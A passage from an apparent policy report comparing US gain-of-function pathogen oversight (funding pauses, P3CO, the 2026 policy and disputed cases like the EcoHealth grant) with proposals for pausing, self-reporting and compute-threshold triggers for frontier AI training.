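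Reactions split roughly as they had in 2017. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of research that could endanger American lives. Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch told *Science* that how officials might apply it could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

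The policy was slow to replace the suspension, and its prohibition took effect before the review that was supposed to release borderline projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued the day the policy was released, kept the flagged projects on hold until agencies had published guidance and the new review body existed. Counting from the release date, the review body was due by October 26, 2026 and the guidance for institutions by November 25. As of early December, it is not clear that the agencies met either deadline. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own committees.

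### Proposals to pause AI training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments should impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

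More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. None of the leading companies announced a pause. Elon Musk, who also signed, launched an AI company four months later.

In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement with a much more demanding condition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support for it.

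By 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of a frontier company, was also discussing the speed of AI development. A government could use the measures in his November essay on pacing the frontier to decide when to slow a developer down, but none of them stops a training run by itself.

Supporters of a pause in frontier AI training argue that safety research and law are falling behind, and that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. Opponents reply that a pause would delay useful systems and favour whichever companies and countries ignored it. Some also fear an "overhang", in which developers accumulate chips and better algorithms during the pause, then make a larger, more sudden jump in capability when it ends. The pathogen funding pauses are more relevant to some of these arguments than to others.

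| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | Pause on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | No new federal money; contractors had to stop | No federal money, new or existing | A new law, or control over chips |
| Scope | Three virus groups; 21 projects, 10 later exempted | Almost any disease-causing agent; about 40 projects, no exceptions | Few companies, but no settled definition of a covered run |
| Checking | Funding records and scientists' own answers | Funding records and scientists' own answers | Would need access to data centres or their records |
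| Condition for ending | A new policy, after 38 months | Guidance and a review body; projects still on hold in September 2026 | Six months or more in the 2023 letter; scientific consensus and public support in the 2025 statement |
| Work moving elsewhere | Feared, but apparently not measured | Feared, but apparently not measured | Likely if only some countries or companies take part |

The largest difference is how a government can enforce a pause. An agency can pause research by declining to fund it, and most academic virologists have no other source for that kind of money. To pause privately funded training runs, a government would have to order the companies to stop and be able to punish them if they didn't. Neither pathogen pause tested that. In 2014, the government only asked researchers it didn't fund to stop. The 2023 letter made a similar request of AI companies, and they didn't pause.

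A pause may be easier to apply to AI, at least in that fewer people would need to be told. METR could compare the safety policies of twelve developers, whereas NIH had to search through all the projects it funded. Defining which runs to stop is harder. A pause only on runs above 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute, would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A much lower limit would stop those runs but also many runs for weaker models, which was roughly the problem with the tuberculosis grants. With either limit, the pause would need a quick way to release runs stopped by mistake.

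Compliance would also be harder to check. NIH knew which scientists it was funding and for what work, but still had to ask them whether their experiments were covered by the pause. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but the same chips can train a new model, run an existing one for customers or do hundreds of small experiments. An inspector who could see only the building and its electricity use would not know which they were doing.

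Both pathogen pauses show how hard it is to set an end date. The government expected to finish within a year the first time and within 120 days the second, and badly missed both targets. A six-month AI pause would probably end before anyone had agreed on the rules meant to follow it. Extending the pause until the rules were ready could take years and would give companies a strong reason to press for any rules, however weak. The 2025 statement avoids weak rules by calling for scientific consensus on safety, but it doesn't specify who would decide when that consensus existed. Experts still disagreed about whether the flu experiments were worth the risk after a 38-month pause and a 1,000-page study.

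Kawaoka's list of mutations is the one suggestive case of overhang. It comes from one laboratory, and the later experiments still had to go through P3CO. The effect could be much larger in AI, because a pause on big training runs would leave companies free to improve their methods on small ones. A pause that also covered smaller experiments would reduce the overhang but would be even harder to check.

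Opponents of an AI pause care most about whether work would move elsewhere, and the pathogen record is least helpful on this question. Shea listed the movement of research to less restrictive countries as a possible harm in 2014, and ASM warned in a 2025 letter that the suspensions would cede American leadership. Neither measured how much research moved. Even a good count from 2014 would tell us little, because 21 grant-funded projects with no commercial product are a poor guide to how companies competing for customers would behave. An AI pause in one country would give foreign developers time to catch up and give its own companies a reason to train abroad. An international agreement, which neither pathogen pause had, is therefore desirable.

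## Experiments that were never referred, and the problem of self-flagging

The funding pauses and the P3CO reviews both depended on someone noticing that a project was covered. P3CO's reviewers saw only the four proposals a funder sent them. The evidence on whether the funder should have sent more comes from audits and from a few experiments that became public for other reasons.

### A trigger without a standard

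Funders decided what to refer by asking whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. In 2023 GAO found that HHS had set no standard for what the phrase meant. One expert told the auditors that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others might take it to mean certain. On either reading, a funder could skip an experiment with a 30% chance of producing an enhanced virus, though most people would surely want it reviewed. HHS's framework pointed to examples in the NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that these just repeated the definition.

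Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. HHS and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) officials admitted that the wording was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance on them. Mary Denigan-Macauley, a GAO director, said that without a consistent definition "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them". U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has sued NIH for its records, quoted her in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

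GAO recommended a written standard. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO still listed the recommendation as not implemented in December 2025, seven months before the 2026 policy replaced the framework.

### Three disputed cases

None of the following projects went to the department for review. In each case the people responsible argued that they had followed the rules, and on a narrow reading they may have been right.

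The best-known case is the Wuhan coronavirus work. In 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The project included making chimeras, viruses assembled from parts of two or more others. In May 2016, during the first funding pause, NIAID staff read a progress report and asked EcoHealth whether the pause covered the work. EcoHealth answered that the new viruses were unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and tell NIAID if any of them grew much faster than expected. NIAID accepted this answer and made the offer a condition of the grant, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

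Emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* suggest the decision was fairly casual. A programme officer sent EcoHealth's assurances to more than a dozen colleagues and asked if they had any concerns. One replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause", and several others agreed in a sentence or less. The Wuhan laboratory had already built two of the chimeras nine months earlier.

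NIAID reviewed the grant again in 2018, under P3CO, and again did not refer it. NIH officials told GAO that the bat viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they could infect humans. But the experiments were partly meant to find out whether the viruses could infect human cells, and by this reasoning a virus that nobody has studied would never count as a potential pandemic pathogen.

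The 2018 terms required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a virus grew more than ten times as well as the natural strain. EcoHealth's next progress report was due in September 2019. NIH was supposed to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but did not ask for this one until July 2021. When it arrived, NIH staff concluded that one virus had exceeded the limit.

EcoHealth denied that the experiment showed enhanced growth and said it had already described the same experiment in the previous year's report. It also said NIH's online system had locked its staff out when they tried to file on time. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that EcoHealth had fully uploaded the report in 2019, and agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification. But NIH had never explained what "immediate" meant. The auditors did not judge the science. EcoHealth could not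 get the underlying records from Wuhan. NIH told the auditors it did not believe these experiments were associated with the virus that caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a chimera that combined the original Covid virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The chimera killed 80% of infected laboratory mice, while natural Omicron caused only mild illness, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*. NIH said that NIAID had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments, and began to examine whether its rules applied, which depended on who had funded the work.

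The university defended itself in The Brink's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022). It had paid for the experiments itself, and said that NIAID's money had only helped to develop tools. Its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had both approved the work. The university denied that the virus had gained any function, because the original strain kills 80 to 100% of these unusually susceptible mice. So the chimera was no deadlier than one of its parents, but much deadlier than the other. The P3CO definition referred to enhancing "a pathogen" and didn't specify which parent to compare the chimera with.

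Even the funding was unclear. The paper cited five NIH grants. When NIH inquired, Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the authors should not have cited three of them because the work fell outside those awards. The other two had paid for equipment. In *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*, Offord quotes the team's director calling the rules "a murky world". Gillum and Vogel (2022) saw the uproar as a sign that both agencies and institutions were struggling to interpret federal guidance.

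The mpox case involved NIH's own laboratories. NIH scientist Bernard Moss told *Science* in 2022 that he planned to put genes from a more lethal version of the mpox virus into a milder one. When a House committee asked about this, HHS and NIH said that nobody had formally proposed or planned the experiment. But NIH's biosafety committee had approved it on June 30, 2015, according to meeting minutes cited in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents About Risky MPVX* (2024). Republican staff accused HHS of misleading them for almost a year and a half. HHS answered that its scientists had never done the experiment and that the House committee knew this. The staff said HHS had produced no documents proving this, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*.

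The accusation of deceit comes from one side of a political dispute, but the approval is documented. The approval probably broke no referral rule, since the 2014 pause did not cover mpox, which was not classed as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. The committee's report put the possible fatality rate of the modified virus at 10 to 15%.

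We can't tell from these cases how often the system missed something. They came to light through a grant report, a preprint and a magazine interview, and there may be many more like them or hardly any. Independent experts could estimate the miss rate by rescreening a random sample of unreferred grants. Neither GAO nor the inspector general tried this.

### Why the person who knows most may not speak up

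The scientist who designs an experiment usually understands it better than anyone who will review it, but also bears most of the burden of declaring it. A declaration brings delay, paperwork and perhaps a refusal. In this field it can also bring public anger. HHS officials told GAO that staff had faced threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. A scientist who says nothing usually faces no consequences, because even a risky experiment will probably end without an accident. The university and the funder's programme staff also want good projects to go ahead, so they are not neutral either.

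Self-flagging can fail even if few people lie. "Reasonably anticipated" required scientists to forecast the risks of their own work, and a scientist who has spent years planning a project will tend to forecast that it is safe. The phrase also gave teams a reason to avoid finding out about risks early. A team that skipped a small pilot study could honestly say that it anticipated no danger, while a team whose pilot hinted at danger would have to anticipate it in the main study.

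Some people do report risky experiments voluntarily. In April 2021 an official at a research institution told the select agent regulators about a planned experiment that could enhance the Covid virus. The rules did not require this, and the government learned of the plan only because the official chose to mention it. That November the CDC added chimeras of the Covid virus and the original SARS virus to its list of regulated agents.

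### The repair in the 2026 policy

Under the 2026 policy, scientists can no longer avoid the question by staying silent. Every life-science proposal seeking federal money, even a harmless one, needs a written attestation from the lead scientist. The institution and the funding agency check it. The agency then passes the attestations to the independent review body, which may randomly audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year.

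The US government also addressed disputes like the one with EcoHealth. If funded work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. An institution that takes federal life-science money must also report similar work paid for by others, as in Boston, but only once a year, and it doesn't need permission for that work.

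A scientist or institution that makes a false attestation can lose its current funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years. The same penalties apply to someone who fails to recognise that a project has become dangerous. Agencies must also write the policy into their awards so that violations are easier to pursue under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what is recovered. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. Agencies have until January 2027 to add these terms, so the terms may not be in force yet.

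The audit is weaker than it may sound. The 25% is a ceiling, so a single false negative has at most a 0.25 chance of an audit. If three false negatives are selected independently, the chance that auditors look at one or more of them is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58.

Auditors also have to recognise a false negative when they read one. If they spot half of them, the chance of catching at least one of the three falls to 1 − 0.875³, or about 0.33. The true share may be lower than half, since more than a dozen NIH scientists were asked about the Wuhan proposal and let it through.

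Would this deter someone who knew that a project was risky? With audits at the maximum rate and auditors who catch half, one false attestation has a 12.5% chance of discovery. Multiplied by a five-year ban, that is an expected loss of about seven and a half months of eligibility, compared with roughly three months for an honest review. If the review body audits only 5% of attestations, the expected loss drops to about six weeks, and lying starts to look cheaper. (The funder's own screening raises the risk of discovery, and the possibility of refusal raises the cost of honesty.)

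Heavier penalties would be less effective with scientists who sincerely think their projects are safe. The penalties might make these scientists more careful, but might also lead them to declare every project, and the review body would then have to find the few dangerous ones among many more submissions.

### Who decides that an AI model is dangerous

AI companies rely on self-flagging even more heavily. Under most of their safety policies, a company's own staff design and run the tests, and its executives decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. The thresholds are often as vague as "reasonably anticipated". In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show meaningful assistance.

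Companies do sometimes flag their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology without definitive evidence that it was. Both companies chose caution when they were unsure, as NIAID's guidance told its staff to do, but both still released the product. Declaring the risk meant adding safeguards, which is a much smaller burden than abandoning a model, so these cases don't show what a company would do if the declaration meant stopping.

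Outside assessments of this system are not very reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 graded seven companies and found that only three reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. It also found that companies seldom explained how a test related to a specific risk. The graders relied largely on public documents and companies' survey answers, so some firms may have tested more than they disclosed.

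A company's statement that a model is below the threshold works much like a negative attestation, and a company can easily reach that conclusion by not testing thoroughly. Testers who give a model poor tools or little time will find fewer dangerous abilities, just as a virologist who skips the pilot study finds no warning signs. An auditor would therefore need to repeat some of the tests and try hard to draw out the model's best performance, not just read the company's summary. US federal law does not require such audits.

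### Finding undeclared training runs

A developer could also fail to declare a training run at all. Pathogen regulators have no good way to find a secret experiment in an ordinary laboratory, but a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators could look for.

Reviewers could learn about training runs that were never referred to them from the owner of the computers. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, and can often guess from the pattern of use that a customer is training a model. This does not help when the developer owns the data centre, because the developer would then be reporting on itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, and companies to report very large computing clusters. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report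 certain large runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the cloud rule was final.

Chip records could fill some of that gap. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a government could record each sale and compare the totals with the clusters that developers declare. The records would show where the chips went but not how they were used. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights they were processing. Inspectors would collect the logs from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a matching training record.

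Random inspection works well for detecting large undeclared runs. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and an undeclared run is using 100,000 of them, or 2%. If inspectors check 150 chips at random while the run is under way, the chance that they find at least one chip being used for it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that inspectors can reach every chip and that nobody has tampered with the logs, and neither would be easy to guarantee.

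Employees could reveal information that can't be obtained from the hardware, such as the purpose of a run or a test result that managers left out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks. An engineer on a training team might not qualify. Protection is also a weaker incentive than a share of the money recovered, which whistleblowers can receive under the False Claims Act. But that Act would rarely apply to a privately funded training run, since there is no federal payment to recover.

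### Whether a reviewer could look at every run

A government might avoid self-flagging for the largest runs by reviewing all of them. If a dozen developers each started three frontier runs a year, a reviewer would have 36 cases, far fewer than the hundreds of projects a year that NIH supported on DURC-listed agents. Developers would still have to declare that a run was large, but its size is much easier to check than whether it is dangerous, which they would no longer have to declare.

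The difficulty is that many important runs are small. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, can change what a model will do at very little cost. Take a model with 7 × 10^10 parameters and a fine-tuning set of 10^8 tokens. By the usual approximation, one pass takes

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

which is less than a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Eight chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could do it in under four hours. If someone used eight of the 5 million chips in the earlier example, an inspection of 150 chips would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding them, and only if it took place that afternoon. Reviewing every run of this size would mean reviewing a large part of ordinary software development.

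Reinforcement learning inside a frontier company is easier to manage. There may be many such runs, but they start from a model the reviewer already knows. The reviewer could approve the base model along with a plan for its later training, and require new tests whenever the developer added a set amount of compute or a new kind of training. A stop-and-report rule like the one in the 2026 policy would cover surprises between those tests. The EcoHealth grant had such a rule, and it failed partly because nobody had defined "immediate" and nobody followed up on the missing report. For a training run, the reviewer should specify in advance which test result stops the work, who must be told and by when. Some test results should also go directly to the reviewer, so that the warning doesn't depend on the developer.

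None of this would cover someone who downloads published weights and fine-tunes them at home. The last practical time to review those runs is before the developer publishes the weights, and the reviewer would have to consider both what the model can already do and what others could fine-tune it to do.

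## What should trigger a review: agent lists, enhancement criteria and compute thresholds

Even if every scientist and company reported honestly, reviewers would see only the projects that the trigger covers. Since 2012 the US government has rewritten its trigger for pathogen research three times, moving from a short list of dangerous microbes towards a judgement about what an experiment might produce. AI lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold for the amount of compute used in a training run. This threshold is much easier to apply than anything in the pathogen rules, but by 2026 it no longer reliably identified the most capable models.

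### From a list of agents to a test of outcomes

The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 covered projects that combined one of the 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or vaccines
- defeating drugs or detection
- making the agent more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making hosts more susceptible
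- recreating an extinct agent

Anyone can check whether a virus is on a list. But officials never put the SARS or Covid viruses on the DURC list, so the DURC policies didn't cover the chimeras in the Wuhan grant, however dangerous they might have been.

P3CO dropped the list and required review when an experiment would produce a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. In *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), the NSABB called these definitions too narrow. Covid shows why, since it killed only a small share of the people it infected but infected so many that millions died. The board wanted reviews to also cover moderately transmissible or moderately virulent pathogens if they could seriously threaten public health or national security. It also wanted the rule to apply whatever pathogen the scientists started from.

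The 2024 policy used both approaches. Category 1 covered work that paired an agent on a longer list, which included all the select agents, with any of nine kinds of outcome. It left most of the oversight to institutions and funders. Category 2 covered work expected to produce a pandemic pathogen, whatever agent the work started with, and sent it to the department for review. The pathogen only had to cause moderate to severe disease. The policy finally defined "reasonably anticipated", using the "non-trivial likelihood" test that the 2026 policy later kept. The 2025 executive order superseded the 2024 policy, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

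The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are almost word for word the seven effects from 2012. The main change is that they now apply to any harmful microbe and can lead to a ban. The work must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", but these can be far smaller than a pandemic. The US government counts, for example, a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity.

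### One experiment under each rule

Suppose a team finds a new bat virus that isn't known to infect people. The virus grows poorly in the laboratory, so the team wants to adapt it to human airway cells to get enough to study. Experts estimate a 10% chance that the adapted virus would spread easily between people. If it did, they would expect moderate illness and few deaths.

| Rule | What decides the case | Result |
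|---|---|---|
| DURC, 2012 and 2014 | The virus is not one of the 15 agents | No review |
| P3CO, 2017 | Moderate illness is not "highly virulent", and 10% may not be "reasonably anticipated" | Probably no review |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | A newly found virus is unlikely to be on the longer list | Probably no review |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any starting virus counts, moderate illness is enough, and 10% is probably "non-trivial" | Probably department-level review |
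| 2026 policy | Any harmful microbe counts, and the work could change which tissues the virus infects | At least a review, possibly a ban |

The 2026 policy would ban the experiment if 10% counts as a "substantial risk", which the policy doesn't specify. It would also ban the experiment if the team "seeks" one of the seven outcomes, even if success is unlikely. The team could honestly say that it seeks only a supply of virus, but a critic could fairly reply that adapting a virus to human cells *is* seeking to change which tissues it infects.

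A list of agents is clear but misses new ones. A test based on an experiment's likely outcome covers more, but someone has to judge that outcome, and officials have erred by being both too narrow and too broad. Under P3CO, NIH reasoned that untested bat viruses were not covered. Under the broad definition of 2025, it suspended tuberculosis studies that its own experts considered safe.

The caseloads also differed, from hundreds of projects a year involving the DURC agents to four referrals in all the time P3CO was in force. These figures show how much work each rule covers, but not how much of that work is dangerous. To find that out, researchers would have to apply all the rules to the same sample of grants and have independent experts rate the risks, and nobody seems to have done this.

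### Compute thresholds in law

AI laws differ more in which models they cover than in what they require of developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Most use training compute as the starting point for deciding coverage.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government |
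| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's 2025 law | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information; report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute costs, or distillation from such a model at a cost of over $5 million | Write a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours |

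New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's rule comes closest to a trigger for prior review. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring it under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission should often hear about a run before it finishes. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users. But the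 Commission has no power to refuse the training run, and neither did the US government under the 2023 order.

That order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Like the DURC rule, this threshold combined a measurable fact with a subject of concern. It would have covered ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train, too little to reach the general threshold. The lower threshold would not have applied to a general chatbot that had also learned a lot of virology.

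California's legislators expected their definition to become outdated. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the department must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are sensible criteria for any trigger. P3CO's outcome test would have done badly on all three. A compute threshold does well on the first two, and reasonably well on the third if inspectors can see the chips or the cloud provider's records.

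### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is useful only if dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

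10^26 / 6^t FLOP.

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

The smaller run is also much harder to find. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 96,000 chips a month, while a 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP run takes about 2,700. If inspectors check 150 of a country's 5 million chips, as in the earlier example, they have about a 95% chance of finding the larger run and about an 8% chance of finding the smaller one.

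Some strong models already fall below the thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation puts its pre-training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Its reported scores were close to those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

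The most important evidence is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. So most of the year's models from one of the three leading developers were probably not "frontier models" as California defines them. Anthropic would still be covered if even one of its models exceeded the threshold.

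Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP because he estimated that leading models used about 100 times more, roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, though Sacks could still be right about the very largest ones. If lawmakers had relied on his estimate and set a threshold just below 10^27, they would have missed most of the Claude models released that year.

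backslashN thought Kaplan's disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir_Nesov, was less worried. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods had cut the requirement about threefold. A developer would then still need around 10^26 to match it. That is a guess built on other guesses, and even if it's right, one more year at the sixfold rate would put such a model well below the threshold.

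The sixfold rate is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, a method gives a fourfold gain at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. A small developer may therefore not get the full benefit of methods tested at the frontier, so the figure of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years may be too low.

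On the other hand, progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Bigger runs also reduce loss, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast. Still, it would be unwise for a law to treat a sixfold rate as constant.

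### Lowering the threshold or measuring something else

Whether to lower the compute threshold every year depends on what the review is for. If the worry is a known ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, the threshold should fall, because a model with that ability is just as dangerous if it cost little to train. If the worry is abilities that no model has had before, reviewers should look at the most advanced models, and the threshold should rise as those models grow. A review meant to address both worries therefore can't rely on a single threshold.

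A falling threshold would also cover more developers over time. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and one of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $4 million, which many start-ups could afford. Sacks's complaint that a low threshold would burden small developers and favour rich ones is therefore reasonable, even if his estimate was wrong. After two years, anybody might also be able to download a model with the same ability, in which case reviewing one more would achieve little. Legislators recognised part of this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

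Counting post-training compute is a good idea, but it wouldn't have fixed the 10^26 threshold in 2026, because California already counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and Anthropic's figures also include post-training. New York's original distillation clause was better targeted. A company can distil a strong model into a new one with little compute of its own, and the clause would have covered the new model because of its origin.

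A regulator could also base the trigger on pre-training loss, which reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Researchers can forecast loss from small trial runs, so the regulator could apply this trigger before a large run starts. In the proposal Kaplan was responding to, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

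But pre-training loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that does much more step-by-step reasoning. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more of this training, which has alignment problems of its own. OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, so a regulator comparing companies would need a common set of test documents and have to keep them out of everyone's training data.

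Capability triggers measure the danger more directly. Company safety policies use them, and the US government has used classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their drawback for prior review is that they require a model to test, so they can stop a release or a later stage of training, but not the start of the run that produces the model.

A partial solution is to test the developer's current model and, if it has crossed a danger threshold, require approval before the developer trains a more capable successor. The regulator could know the result before the run began, and an outside tester could check it. This would work fairly well for established companies, which improve their models in steps, but it would fail for a newcomer with no earlier model or for a run that produced a sudden jump in ability.

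A rule could also trigger review by the kind of work, much as the pathogen policies list kinds of experiment. In November 2026 a California state report recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such a rule would not depend on FLOP, but it would be about as hard to apply as P3CO, because AI already does much of the work of building new models and officials would have to decide how little human input is too little.

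### Triggers based on the company

A regulator could instead decide which companies to oversee and then review everything important they do. Revenue and staff numbers are easier to check than the abilities of an untrained model, and they stay useful as algorithms improve. This oversight could also cover post-training, internal deployment and small experiments, which a compute threshold can miss.

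California's law does this in part, since its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue alone is a poor test. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has more tests and would cover such a company. The tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 staff working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 FLOP.

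The ballot measure also has a capability requirement, so it would not cover a large company that has unremarkable models or only does routine AI work. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a similar proposal, in which a new state commission would set the capability threshold. The drawback of adding a capability requirement is that there must again be a model to test.

A company test can't be the only trigger for prior review, because a frontier developer does too many training runs for anyone to approve each one. The regulator would also need a rule for projects, perhaps covering every new pre-training run above a modest size and any large increase in reinforcement learning. The two rules together would resemble the DURC rule of 2012, with a list of companies in place of the 15 agents. They would also leave the same gap, because a small firm not on the list could distil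 a frontier model or fine-tune published weights without review.

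## Whether danger can be predicted before a model is trained

How well a review before training works depends largely on how well people can judge danger in advance. In 2014 and 2015, opposing sides in the flu dispute published risk estimates with all their inputs, so we can see exactly where they disagreed.

### Two estimates of the same kind of flu experiment

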